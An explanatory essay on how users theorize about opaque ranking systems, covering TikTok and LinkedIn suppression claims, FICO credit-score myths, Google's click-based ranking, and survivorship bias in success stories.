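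Researchers can look for hidden suppression without leaks by auditing a platform from the outside. Ibrahim and Girmay review several such audits. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) repeatedly tested about 25,000 US Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. This is evidence against both the claim that shadowbans don't exist and the belief that they explain most disappointing posts.

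Other audits have found political tilts in algorithms' recommendations. Huszár and colleagues (2022) drew on a group of users whom Twitter had randomly excluded from its ranking algorithm, and found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports an audit using "sock puppets", accounts that researchers create and control, in New York, Texas and Georgia. These accounts encountered more than 340,000 videos over 27 weeks and 381 runs. Both studies support the suspicion that a feed can favor one side, but neither can show why an individual user's post did badly. The Twitter study also found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification.

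### How an audit can find suppression that isn't there

Ibrahim and Girmay's own audit shows how easily a researcher could reach a wrong conclusion. In April 2026 they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 TikTok accounts that took opposing sides on immigration enforcement, Donald Trump or Israel and Palestine. When they pooled the hourly readings, views per follower differed between the two sides of the Israel/Palestine dispute by an amount that chance alone would produce less than once in 10^140 tries. When they compared the data account by account instead, the gap disappeared on all three topics.

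The pooled comparison went wrong because it treated repeated readings of the same video as independent. A video that is popular at noon is still popular at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no information. The 173,050 readings of relevant videos carried about as much information as 960 separate videos, and those came from only a few dozen accounts. To measure each test's false-positive rate, the researchers randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts, which removes any real effect of politics. The pooled test still found a significant difference 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the account-level test.

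The two sides also differed in ways besides their opinions. The typical pro-Palestine account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and views don't rise in proportion to followers, so measuring views per follower makes big accounts look suppressed. Most of the pro-Palestine accounts' videos were in Arabic. The pro-Israel videos were much older when the researchers first recorded them, so they'd had more time to collect views.

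With only 31 accounts on Trump and 25 on Israel and Palestine, the study could rule out very large differences between the two sides but not moderate ones. Its estimates are compatible with a pro-Trump account getting more views per follower than an anti-Trump account in nearly three-quarters of all possible pairings. The study also compared one side with the other, so it would miss a policy that reduced the reach of all political videos equally.

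Ibrahim and Girmay did find one difference that held up. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestine videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the other side. They suggest that people mistake an unusually engaged audience for a suppressed one. This may be right, since a creator with enthusiastic viewers could reasonably expect more of them, but they measured videos and did not ask creators what they believed.

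### The TikTok outage of January 2026

On January 22, 2026, a group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business. One was Oracle, led by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Within days, users were accusing the new owners of suppressing videos about immigration raids, the shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A California state senator, Scott Wiener, said his video about a bill to let people sue immigration agents had zero views. The governor of California announced a review. *Censorship questions for TikTok* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that people were uninstalling the app 130% more often than in the previous month, though daily users rose by 2%.

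TikTok blamed a power cut at a data center on January 25. It said the zero view counts were a display error and the real counts were safe, according to The Washington Times (2026). Reason (2026) pointed out that several National Football League posts also reportedly showed zero views, which a plan to silence critics of immigration raids would not explain.

Eight academics tested the claims more systematically in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* They tracked public videos with political keywords such as "ice", "alex pretti" and "epstein", and compared them with videos about recipes and the Oscars. The number of posts on every topic fell to almost zero on January 25 and recovered together, and total views followed the same pattern. If TikTok had targeted politics, only the political posts should have fallen. The analysis covered more than 100,000 videos,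 according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

This is good evidence against a broad political purge in those weeks, and the recipe videos make it much stronger than a chart of political videos alone would have been. But TikTok could still have suppressed a few posts without changing the totals, or reduced anti-Trump videos while pro-Trump videos using the same keywords took their place. The academics also had no access to private messages.

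Users had their best evidence in private messages. For NPR's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026), reporters tried to send the name themselves and found that TikTok blocked it for some users but not others. TikTok confirmed the inconsistency and said that it had no rule against the name and was still looking for the cause. So users were right that something was blocking their messages. Their suspicions about the motive are less well supported, because a block that affects only some senders looks more like a faulty filter than an order from the owners.

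### When the platform denies it

Kelley Cotter argued in *"Shadowbanning is not a thing"* (2023) that a platform's denials of shadowbanning can themselves cause harm. She studied a dispute over shadowbans among Instagram influencers, who had compared notes and built up detailed knowledge of what happened to their posts. People still tended to believe the company over the influencers, because only the company knew how its algorithm worked. Cotter calls it "black box gaslighting" when a platform uses its authority over a secret system to make users doubt what they know about it and to make their criticism look uninformed.

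The platforms say that users mistake technical faults and ordinary fluctuations for hidden moderation. A TikTok spokesperson told the Associated Press that it was inaccurate to attribute the January problems to anything but technical issues, and this seems to have been true for most of the videos. But a company may well be right and still have no convincing way to show it. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight academics, told NPR that TikTok could say almost anything about its algorithm "and we can't verify it".

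False accusations do harm too. The Good Authority article describes a "Suspect's Dividend": if people will accuse a company of political favoritism whatever it does, the company has less to lose by actually practicing it. This is compatible with Cotter's argument, which concerns users who lose confidence in a belief they have good grounds for, while the dividend comes from poorly grounded accusations. Both problems shrink when outsiders can check the claim.

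The exact wording of a company's denial also matters. A company can truthfully say it has no rule against a word while a filter blocks that word by mistake. TikTok's past policies on disabled users show that a platform can limit people's reach for what it considers their own protection, which its staff might not think of as suppression.

### The LinkedIn experiments

In late 2025 women on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, began presenting themselves as men to see whether more people would see their posts. The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* (2025) and Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, reported these results:

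| User | What she changed | What she reported |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Made her profile and posts more "male-coded", using ChatGPT | Impressions quadrupled within a week |
| Lucy Ferguson | Her name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days |
| Rosie Taylor | Only her gender setting | People reached up 220% |
| Rachel Maron | Removed her pronouns, then changed her gender setting a week later | A reposted text went from under 150 impressions to 30,717 |
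| Cass Cooper | Presented herself as a white man, then as a Black man | Reach fell, and fell further as a Black man |

Cooper, who is Black, had suspected that the white women's results would not hold for everyone. The Washington Post also reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found women and men whose reach had not meaningfully changed.

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, replied that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is, but do use signals such as a person's position, industry, network and activity. She added that side-by-side snapshots are unreliable because the amount of content on the site keeps growing.

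Chance could produce many of the dramatic results. Suppose gender makes no difference, 1,000 people try the switch, and one account in ten would see its views triple that week anyway. Then 100 people have a startling result to post, and the other 900 have little reason to post. People are also likely to try the experiment when their views are low, and an account in a slump will often recover whatever its owner does. Cornish, for example, had spent months puzzling over her falling reach.

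Several of the tests also changed more than one thing. Cornish replaced words such as "communicator" with phrases like "driving ethical growth". If the new wording is why her posts got more views, LinkedIn could be telling the truth about the gender setting while still favoring a style of writing that more men use. A male name and photo could also lead readers to engage more with a post, which would cause the algorithm to promote it. Taylor's test is the most informative of the five because she reported changing only the gender setting, but it is a single before-and-after comparison.

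The wording explanation is plausible because LinkedIn had recently added large language models to the systems that distribute posts. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) gave three language models batches of 100 real Twitter posts and asked them to recommend ten. Even when the models saw only the text, two favored posts by men and the third slightly favored posts by women. When asked for controversial posts, all three favored men. The experiment didn't use LinkedIn's system or posts, so it doesn't show which way that system leans, but it does show that a recommender can treat men and women unequally without being given their gender. Jain's statement, even if completely true, therefore doesn't settle what the women wanted to know.

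Cindy Gallop, a campaigner for women in business whose complaints had inspired Cornish, had run a better-designed test that summer. She and some friends, including two men with far fewer followers, published the same post. Hers reached about 800 people, less than 1% of her followers, while each of the men got several thousand impressions. The wording can't explain the gap, but any other difference between the accounts could, such as who follows them and how those followers have reacted before.

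Those differences can matter a great deal. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) studied Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a feed with its own ranking algorithm. They found 64,853 sets of posts by different people with exactly the same text, published within two hours of each other and competing for the same top-50 list. In 33% of the sets, one copy made the list while another did not. People whom a feed had listed before did better, beating newcomers with more followers 74% of the time. Many of the duplicates were headlines and greetings, and LinkedIn works differently. But if identical posts fare this differently on Bluesky, Gallop's comparison of a few accounts can't show that gender made the difference.

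### What a sound test would need

A sound version of the LinkedIn test would randomize when each person appears as a man. Volunteers would write their posts in advance, then toss a coin before publishing each one to decide whether to set their profile to male or female, keeping the name, photo and wording the same. This would prevent people from choosing to switch during a slump, and holidays or changes to the algorithm would affect both settings equally on average. Separate groups could test the wording, or the name and photo, in the same way.

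The posts also have to be comparable, so volunteers could write pairs of posts on the same subject and of similar length, schedule them for the same hour of the week, and flip the coin to decide which post goes out under which setting. Publishing the same text twice from one account is a poor alternative because followers may already have seen it.

Before the first post, the organizers would publish the measure they will use (say, impressions after seven days), the number of posts and the method of analysis. They would also commit to publishing every volunteer's results, including unremarkable ones. Choosing the analysis in advance matters because there is usually more than one reasonable way to do it. Ibrahim and Girmay analyzed their TikTok data in 24 defensible ways, and 19 gave a significant result, though not all 19 showed TikTok favoring the same side.

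A test like this need not be large if the effect is as big as the viral posts suggest. Let $r$ be the ratio between the typical reach of a post under the male setting and under the female setting, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of reach, which measures how much posts vary by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of posts needed under each setting is roughly

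$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

Suppose $\sigma = 1$, so that posts commonly differ from the average by a factor of nearly three. If the male setting quadrupled reach, as Cornish's new profile appeared to do, about ten posts under each setting would be enough to detect it. Detecting a 25% advantage would take about 315 posts under each setting, and a 10% advantage more than 1,700. The formula treats posts as independent, so ideally each would come from a different account. A few dozen volunteers could therefore check the most dramatic claims in a week or two, but not the modest bias that many of them may have had in mind.

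LinkedIn could look for a smaller gap in its own records. In *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), outside researchers analyzed data from 70 million LinkedIn feed rankings through a system that added statistical noise to protect individual users. They compared industries, but LinkedIn could allow the same kind of query for gender. Finding a gap would still not establish its cause, since men and women on the site differ in their jobs, their networks and the subjects they post about. LinkedIn would have to run a randomized experiment to separate those causes, and let outsiders see the result.

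## What do people believe about credit scores and search rankings, where some rules are published?

FICO, whose credit scores most US lenders use, and Google both publish much more about their rules than LinkedIn, which has disclosed only a few of the signals that determine who sees a post. FICO lists the five parts of its score and how much each one counts, yet many Americans hold beliefs about their scores that the list contradicts. Website owners have argued for more than a decade about the rules Google doesn't publish.

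### What FICO publishes

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely someone is to repay a debt. FICO calculates it from the person's credit report, a record of their loans, cards and payments. FICO describes five categories, and its short descriptions leave a lot to guess:

| Category | Weight | What it covers | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Whether the person paid past accounts on time | How much one late payment costs |
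| Amounts owed | 30% | How much credit the person is using | What level of debt is best |
| Length of credit history | 15% | How long the person has had credit | How long is long enough |
| New credit | 10% | How often there are credit inquiries and new accounts | Whose inquiries count |
| Credit mix | 10% | The mix of cards, mortgages and other loans | Which mix is best |

Even the weights are easy to misread. The percentages describe how important each category is in general, and *What's in my FICO® Scores?*, myFICO's guide for consumers, explains that the importance varies from one person to another. A borrower who knows that scores usually run from 300 to 850 might wrongly conclude that payment history, weighted at 35%, is worth 35% of those 550 points, or about 190. Someone who got her first card six months ago has hardly any payment history for FICO to judge, and she can't tell from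 the weights how many points she would lose for a late payment.

### Balances, income and checking the score

Many borrowers lose money because they think that leaving part of a credit card bill unpaid raises their score. FICO and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, both say it doesn't.

A borrower could reason from facts to the belief that owing a little is better than owing nothing, since a long record of using credit helps and 30% of the score depends on amounts owed. She may not know that card companies usually report the balance on the monthly statement, before the customer has paid it. If she spends $500 and then pays the whole bill, her report still shows that she uses the card. Leaving the $500 unpaid for a year at 22% interest would cost her about $110 and gain her nothing.

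Estimates of how many people believe that carrying a balance helps a credit score depend heavily on the question asked. FICO's *The Informed Borrower Opportunity* (2026) reports a February 2026 Harris Poll of 2,059 US adults, in which 72% either believed that carrying small balances helps or were unsure. That figure overstates how many people believe the myth, because those who are unsure have no theory to act on. In a NerdWallet survey reported by Newsday, 46% thought leaving a balance was better for the score than paying in full.

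People who feel well informed about their finances are often wrong about credit scores too. WTOP (2026) reported a survey in which 51% of respondents called themselves "very" knowledgeable about personal finances. Almost 60% of that group said that carrying a balance raises a credit score, and about 43% thought their score and report might combine with a partner's after marriage.

The standard advice to keep balances low doesn't correct the belief that a small debt is better than none, since a person can follow the advice and still believe this. In *Consumer Knowledge about Credit Scores has Steadily Declined* (2019), the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, reported that 66% of people knew that a low card balance helps raise a low score, down from 85% in 2012. Some of that 66% could easily have been carrying a balance and paying interest on purpose. The share who knew that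 people have more than one credit score also fell, from 78% to 62%. FICO's categories were public throughout those years, so publishing them was not enough to keep people informed.

Many people also mistakenly believe that earning more directly raises the score. In the Harris Poll, 67% thought that income counts directly or were unsure. In a Consumer Federation of America (2005) survey, 45% of people said a much better-paid job would directly raise their score, and 40% said the same about inheriting a million dollars. All five categories in FICO's published rules come from the credit report, which doesn't record income.

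But lenders often ask about income separately when deciding whether to lend and how much. A borrower who thinks a raise will help her get a mortgage may therefore be right, even if she is wrong to think it will improve her credit score. She is treating the score and the lender as a single evaluator, much as job seekers use "ATS" to mean everything between the application form and the recruiter.

The Harris Poll also found that 22% believed checking their own score could lower it. The mistake is understandable, because FICO's "new credit" category counts "inquiries" and its short description doesn't specify whose. A lender's check on a new application can lower the score slightly, but a person's own check has no effect. Someone who avoids checking may miss an error in her report. She also misses the kind of feedback that researchers gave borrowers in an experiment by showing them their scores.

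FICO is less convincing when it infers a belief from people's behavior. In the same poll, 24% of respondents had skipped a payment or paid less than the minimum in the past year because of inflation. FICO presents this as a sign that people underestimate the damage to their scores, because lenders typically report a payment below the minimum as missed. Some borrowers may think that a partial payment protects their score, but others may have known about the damage and not had the money.

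### What a rejection notice explains

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that applies it require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the passing score. Most job applicants have no such right. Lenders usually comply by giving reason codes, short standard phrases such as "length of credit history" or "too many recent inquiries". FICO supplies similar phrases, called score factors, with each score.

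A reason code names a factor but not how far the applicant fell short on it. The official commentary on the regulation says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a notice can list "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short. The notice also doesn't have to say what would have been enough, or whether fixing one problem would have changed the decision.

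Lenders can also choose the reasons in more than one way. The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant got 30 points for her card balances and 20 for the length of her credit history. Compared with people who just passed, who averaged 45 and 30, she fell 15 points short on balances and 10 on history, so her balances are the bigger problem. Compared with all applicants, who averaged 40 and 45, she fell 10 points short on balances and 25 on history, so her short history is the bigger problem.

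A lender could accurately tell a rejected applicant that her card balances are too high or that her credit history is too short. She can pay down her cards this month, but she can only wait for her history to get longer. A notice that lists several reasons will probably include both, but she still can't tell which change would get her the loan soonest. So even a truthful notice leaves her to form a theory about what to do next.

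### When lenders use other models and other data

Reason codes suit a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. A recent late payment might count heavily against someone with no savings but hardly at all against someone with a year's income in the bank. These models have no fixed number of points for "late payment", so the lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed to the decision. Different methods can rank the factors differently.

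The law still requires lenders to give specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told them that using a complicated model did not excuse them from this duty. But a specific reason may be a less useful guide to action when its effect depends on many other facts about the borrower.

New kinds of data can also make a mistaken belief correct. If a lender examines an applicant's bank account, regular pay may count in her favor, so the belief that income matters would be right for that lender but wrong for a standard FICO score. In the Harris Poll, 51% of people thought that all credit scores are calculated the same way or were unsure, so they may not think to ask which score a piece of advice refers to.

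FICO says that one of its newer scores, FICO Score 10T, includes rental data, but a tenant benefits only if someone reports her rent to the credit bureaus. A tenant who hears that "rent now counts" could pay on time for years and gain nothing because her landlord never reported it or her bank uses an older score.

### What Google publishes and what it withholds

Google discloses the kinds of evidence it uses to rank pages but, unlike FICO, gives no weights. According to *Automatically generating and ranking results*, Google works out what a search means, then assesses the relevance, quality and usability of pages and takes into account the user's location and settings. The most basic sign of relevance is that a page contains the same words as the search. Links from other prominent websites are one sign of quality. Pages that load quickly and work on a phone may rank higher when everything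 else is about equal.

Google adds that the weight of each factor varies with the search, so freshness matters more for news than for the definition of a word. This makes any general theory about what raises a page's ranking unreliable. A site owner who updates his news page daily and sees it rise might do the same to his page on how to tie a bow tie, with no effect on its ranking.

Google could publish many of the missing details if it wanted to, because they aren't all hidden inside a machine-learning model. An exhibit that the Department of Justice released from its antitrust case against Google describes almost every ranking signal as "hand-crafted". Engineers look at data such as page content, clicks and ratings from human reviewers, then fit a formula and work out the thresholds.

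Google's main argument for secrecy is that people would exploit the rules. In its appeal, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, the company says the court-ordered disclosures would probably bring more spam and misleading pages into the results. FICO risks less by telling people that payment history counts for 35% of their score, because the obvious way to improve a payment history is to pay on time, while links and clicks are much easier to fake.

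Site owners infer the unpublished rules from whatever evidence they can find. The search engine optimization (SEO) industry works to get pages to rank higher, and its consultants study Google's patents, its employees' remarks and changes in the rankings. Some also run experiments. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the SEO company Moz, ran several from 2013 to 2015 to see whether searches and clicks could move a page up the results.

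### Where consultants draw the line

Consultants have to guess what Google will punish as well as what it rewards. In 2011 the New York Times exposed the retailer J.C. Penney for having many irrelevant pages link to its site, which raised its rankings just before the holiday shopping season. In response, Google pushed the site far down the results.

*Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarizes a 2019 article by the sociologist Malte Ziewitz, based on fieldwork with SEO consultants in Britain. Google publishes guidelines on good and bad techniques, but Ziewitz found that consultants often worked in a gray area between the two. They had to keep deciding what was acceptable, which he calls "ethical work". He concludes that designers and policymakers should stop dividing users into honest ones and cheats, and treat these moral judgments as a normal part of dealing with any system that ranks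 people.

J.C. Penney's links were still gaming, because they changed what Google measured without making the shop better or more relevant. At the other extreme, a plumber who adds the name of the town he serves to his website is telling customers something they need to know. Ziewitz's argument is more useful for the cases in between. Kozlowska asks whether trading links is acceptable when paying for them is not, and whether a struggling small business deserves more leeway than a big retailer.

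A useful test, as with a reworded résumé, is whether the change makes the evaluator's estimate more accurate. Two florists who link to each other only to rise in the rankings make Google's estimate less accurate, even if no money changes hands and both shops are small. A supplier's link to a shop that sells its flowers gives Google accurate information, even if the florist asked for it. But a consultant can't rely on this test alone. Google decides what to penalize and can change its policy, so a client may lose traffic over a link that any reasonable person would call honest.

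### Did Google rank pages by clicks?

Many site owners believed that Google ranks a page higher if more searchers click on it and stay there. Google's employees discouraged this idea for years. According to Search Engine Land's *Former Googler*, Gary Illyes of Google said in 2015 that the company used clicks mainly to evaluate its results and run experiments. He said that ranking pages directly by clicks would make little sense because so many people were trying to distort the clicks. He acknowledged an exception for personalized results, since someone who has clicked on Apple the company before will probably want it again.

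The denials later became blunter. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2019) quotes Illyes dismissing theories about click rates and "dwell time", the time a visitor spends on a page, as "generally made up crap". When asked that November whether dwell time and similar measures affect rankings, his colleague Martin Splitt replied, "We're not using such metrics", according to *Another Google Says We Don't Use User Behavior As A Ranking Factor* (2019).

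Eric Lehman, who had worked on search at Google for 17 years, gave a different account when he testified in the antitrust trial in September 2023. He said Google had avoided confirming that it used clicks in ranking, because people could use that knowledge to manipulate the results. Google tried not to deny it outright, he said, while "not encouraging the belief that we do". In one of his slides, he had told colleagues to discuss clicks only with people who needed to know. Lehman also said that the secrecy was debatable because "pretty much everybody knows Google uses clicks in ranking". The court then closed the session to the public to hear more.

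The judge's ruling in August 2024 described Navboost, a system that records which results people clicked after each search. Google trains it on 13 months of data. Lehman called it "just a giant table", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*. The table lists how many clicks each page received for each search. Google's newer language models depend less on clicks, but the judge found that they had not replaced Navboost.

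So the site owners were right that clicks affect rankings. The court found that Google's click data includes whether and how quickly a searcher returns to the results page, which is close to what most people mean by dwell time. Splitt's answer might still be literally true if he meant only the visit times that website owners measure with Google's analytics software, but few site owners could have guessed that.

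Google's published description was more accurate than its spokesmen's statements, because it acknowledges that the company uses "interaction data" to judge relevance. Danny Sullivan, who represented Google to the search industry, later confirmed that it uses such signals. He told Search Engine Roundtable that Google had already said so in answer to the site's questions in 2019, the same year as the two denials in which Google employees ridiculed the theory.

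A site owner who knows that clicks matter still doesn't know what to do. He might pay people to click on his page, but Google tries to filter out those clicks. And if his page appears for a search that only five people make each month, Navboost has very little to record.

### What the leaked documents added

Fishkin described the leak in SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (May 2024). Erfan Azimi, an SEO practitioner, had shown him more than 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation listing 14,014 attributes, or types of data that Google's software can store. The documents had been on the code-sharing site GitHub from late March to early May, apparently by mistake. According to ProMarket, Google confirmed that they were authentic but warned that some might be outdated or incomplete.

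The list included attributes called "goodClicks", "badClicks" and "lastLongestClicks", which fit the testimony about Navboost. It did not give the weight of any attribute or show which ones Google used for ranking. Fishkin rightly warned readers not to point to a single attribute as proof, though he thought most were probably in use because the documents marked some others as retired. He had a stake in the answer, as Google's staff had mocked his theories about clicks for years.

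The documents list 14,014 attributes, so almost anyone with a theory about Google could find one that seems to confirm it. For example, Google had denied considering the age of a website's domain. If the documents contain a field for domain age, that would contradict a claim that Google never collects the information, but it wouldn't show that older sites rank higher. Google might keep the date to catch spammers who register thousands of new sites.

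Some consultants turned the attribute names into advice. Zyppy's *How Google Click Signals Drive SEO Rankings and AI Answers* tells site owners to attract more clicks but avoid clickbait, because visitors who leave disappointed may generate "badClicks". Zyppy can't know exactly how Google counts bad clicks, but someone who follows the advice will write accurate titles and more useful pages, so an unproven theory can lead to honest adaptation.

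The court's later ruling on remedies, excerpted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, mentions two exhibits suggesting that Google measures a page's popularity partly through visits in Chrome, its web browser. The judge declined to say more because nobody had testified about it. Site owners who suspect that Chrome visits affect rankings now have better evidence than before the trial, but they still don't know how much those visits count.

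### How to get cited in an AI answer

Many searchers now read an answer written by an AI, with links to a few sources, and site owners want to be among those sources. Consultants sell help with this as generative engine optimization (GEO) or answer engine optimization (AEO). One popular idea is to add an llms.txt file, which gives language models a plain summary of the website. Others are to break pages into short, self-contained chunks, rewrite them to suit AI systems, or plant mentions of a brand across the web.

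Google rejects all of these tactics in its guide to AI search. Search Engine Journal reports that the guide's "mythbusting" section lists llms.txt, chunking and inauthentic mentions as things site owners can ignore. Search Engine Roundtable lists the headings, which also include rewriting content for AI systems. Google had already told owners in its 2025 guidance that they didn't need new AI text files or special markup. It instead recommends clear writing for human readers, sensible headings and good images.

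The dispute over clicks gave site owners some reason to doubt Google's denials, but Google has little motive to mislead them about llms.txt. If the file helped Google's AI find good pages, the company would presumably want everyone to have one. Google would want to discourage planted mentions, though, whether or not they worked. Also, when Google tells site owners that they "don't need" a tactic, the tactic may still have some effect.

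Google's advice covers only its own search engine, so site owners can't learn from it whether ChatGPT or another assistant reads llms.txt files. Comparing sites with and without the file would be a weak test of whether it helps, because the owners who add it are probably the ones working hardest to be cited. The file could look useful even if it did nothing. A firmer answer would require adding the file to a random half of a large group of sites and counting citations for both halves over the following months.

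## How do success stories create false theories?

Site owners who add an llms.txt file are more likely to write about it if ChatGPT then cites their pages than if nothing changes. Job seekers and people who post online are similarly selective about what they share. Their readers can come to believe in a trick that does nothing, even if every story they read is true. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed a filter and overlooking those that didn't.

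### How a useless trick comes to look good

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs through a filter that passes 2% of them. A fifth of them use a trick, such as pasting the job advert into the résumé in white text, which doesn't affect their chances. Among the applicants who pass, half of those who used the trick post about it, because they think they have discovered something. Only 5% of the others post, because they have little to tell.

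| | Used the trick | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Failed | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| Passed | 40 | 160 |
| Passed and posted about it | 20 | 8 |

Readers see 28 success stories, and 20 of them (71%) feature the trick. The 1,960 people who used it and failed could correct the impression that it works, but few people publicize a rejection.

The odds that a story features the trick depend on how common the trick is, how well it works and how readily people post about it:

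$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.02}{0.02}\times\frac{0.50}{0.05}=2.5$$

Only the middle fraction measures whether the trick works, and readers can't separate it from the other two. If the trick cut a person's chance of passing from 2% to 0.8%, the odds would still be 1, so half of the success stories would recommend it.

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* that people can learn from successes alone if the sample is representative and they know how common the feature is in the whole population. In this example, 20% of all 200 winners used the trick, and so did 20% of all applicants. Anyone with both numbers could tell that the trick doesn't help, but people scrolling through posts have neither number. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, makes the same point to his students with the example that all successful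 executives brush their teeth (Krakovsky, 2004).

### Why risky methods look better than they are

Survivorship bias also makes risky methods look better than they are. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Denrell argued that managers learn from a biased sample because they can observe only the companies that survived. A risky practice that has no effect on average performance can therefore seem to improve it.

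Suppose creators on a video site choose between a cautious style and a risky one. Both styles score 50 on average, and the scores follow a bell curve. The standard deviation is 5 for the cautious style and 15 for the risky one. Creators who score below 40 give up and delete their channels. The average score of those who remain is

$$\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)},\qquad a=\frac{40-\mu}{\sigma}$$

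where $\mu$ is the original average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\phi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$, and $\Phi(a)$ is the share of creators who vanish. This gives about 50.3 for the cautious survivors and 56.4 for the risky ones. A newcomer who compares the surviving channels would conclude that risk adds six points. She wouldn't see that about 25% of the risky creators vanished, against 2% of the cautious ones.

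The risky style could look better even if it were worse on average. If its true average were 45, the survivors would average about 54, because that figure would exclude the 37% of those who tried it who had vanished.

The distortion is even greater when people study only stars. When both groups average 50, about 9% of the risky creators score above 70, but only about 3 in 100,000 of the cautious ones do. A podcast that interviewed only creators above 70 would feature almost no cautious ones. Denrell told Krakovsky about a seminar on people who had founded several companies, where the speaker praised their persistence and ability to win over skeptics. Denrell thought these traits were also necessary "in order to fail spectacularly", since losing a fortune on a bad idea requires sticking to it and persuading others to pay.

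Taking the risk can still be sensible, depending on where the pass mark is. If an employer interviews only applicants who score above 70, and a score of 20 is no worse for an applicant than a score of 65, the risky method is the better choice. But if the pass mark is 40, the cautious method succeeds 98% of the time and the risky one only 75%. The success stories would sound much the same in both cases, so an applicant can't tell from them which situation she is in.

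The most successful people can also be poor models to copy. *A normative theory of luck* describes conditions under which the highest performers have less merit, on average, than people who did slightly less well, because the highest performers' results depended more on luck. A creator with one enormous hit may therefore have less to teach than one whose videos regularly do fairly well.

### Do readers allow for the missing failures?

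Lifchits and colleagues used bets on startup companies to test whether readers discount success stories because they know that the failures are missing. They recruited 1,650 people online and told them that a "unicorn" is a startup worth more than $1 billion. One group saw five unicorns, each with the name of a founder who had graduated from college. Another saw the same five companies with founders who had dropped out, since companies such as Facebook and Spotify had founders of both kinds. A control group saw no examples. Everyone then bet on either an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, and would win $1 if that founder had built a unicorn.

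The people who saw examples had to confirm that the researchers had chosen those examples because the founders were graduates, or because they were dropouts. They also read that plenty of unicorns had founders of the opposite kind. The study had 1,317 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed the comprehension checks.

| Examples shown | Participants | Bet on the graduate |
|---|---|---|
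| Five graduates | 451 | 87% |
| None | 460 | 47% |
| Five dropouts | 406 | 32% |

The choice of examples shifted the bets by 55 percentage points and also shifted beliefs. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), confidence averaged 45 among people who saw graduates and −21 among those who saw dropouts.

Many participants also made up a causal explanation, although the researchers had offered none, and this is how a handful of stories can become a folk theory. Some wrote that finishing college takes persistence, and others wrote that dropouts are more creative. Among those who gave an explanation, 85% of the people who had seen graduates argued for the graduate, compared with 38% of those who had seen dropouts. People who saw no examples were the most likely to offer an explanation, so the examples mainly changed which side people argued for.

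The 55-point gap probably overstates how far beliefs moved, because a forced choice can turn a slight leaning into a complete switch. The money was also a weak incentive. The researchers gave each founder a 1 in 500 chance of success, so the average bonus was a fifth of a cent. But most people in every group said they were at least fairly confident, which is hard to explain if they were just guessing. Five names in a table are also much less persuasive than a video in which someone describes how she finally got hired.

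The experiment found a large effect even after people had read and acknowledged a warning. It can't show how much the warning helped, because everyone who saw examples received it. Lifchits and colleagues cite earlier studies in which prompting people to think about the evidence they had not seen reduced the bias, so a more specific warning might reduce it more.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, went further and told participants exactly how the evidence arose. Participants decided whether to invest in projects, each of which succeeded if the equivalent of three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. They saw one of the dice and the results of only those past projects that earlier investors had backed. Because participants knew the rule, they could have worked out the odds without the past results.

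The past results are misleading because they cover only the projects that earlier investors backed. Suppose those investors saw the first die and backed a project only if it showed 8 or more. A newcomer sees a 5 on the second die and looks up past projects that also had a 5 there. About 30% of them succeeded, but only 10% of all projects with a 5 on that die would succeed, counting those nobody backed. Participants still relied heavily on the record and invested too readily. In a second experiment, the great majority at least partly ignored how the past projects had been selected. A simpler setup reduced the error, but a substantial amount remained.

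The bias got worse for naive investors when the researchers replaced one in three human players with a computer that made no such mistakes. Better investors back better projects, which makes the visible record look even better. The same thing can happen with job advice. An applicant with good judgment might message hiring managers only when she fits the job closely, and truthfully report that half of them reply. Someone who copies her by messaging every hiring manager he can find will do much worse.

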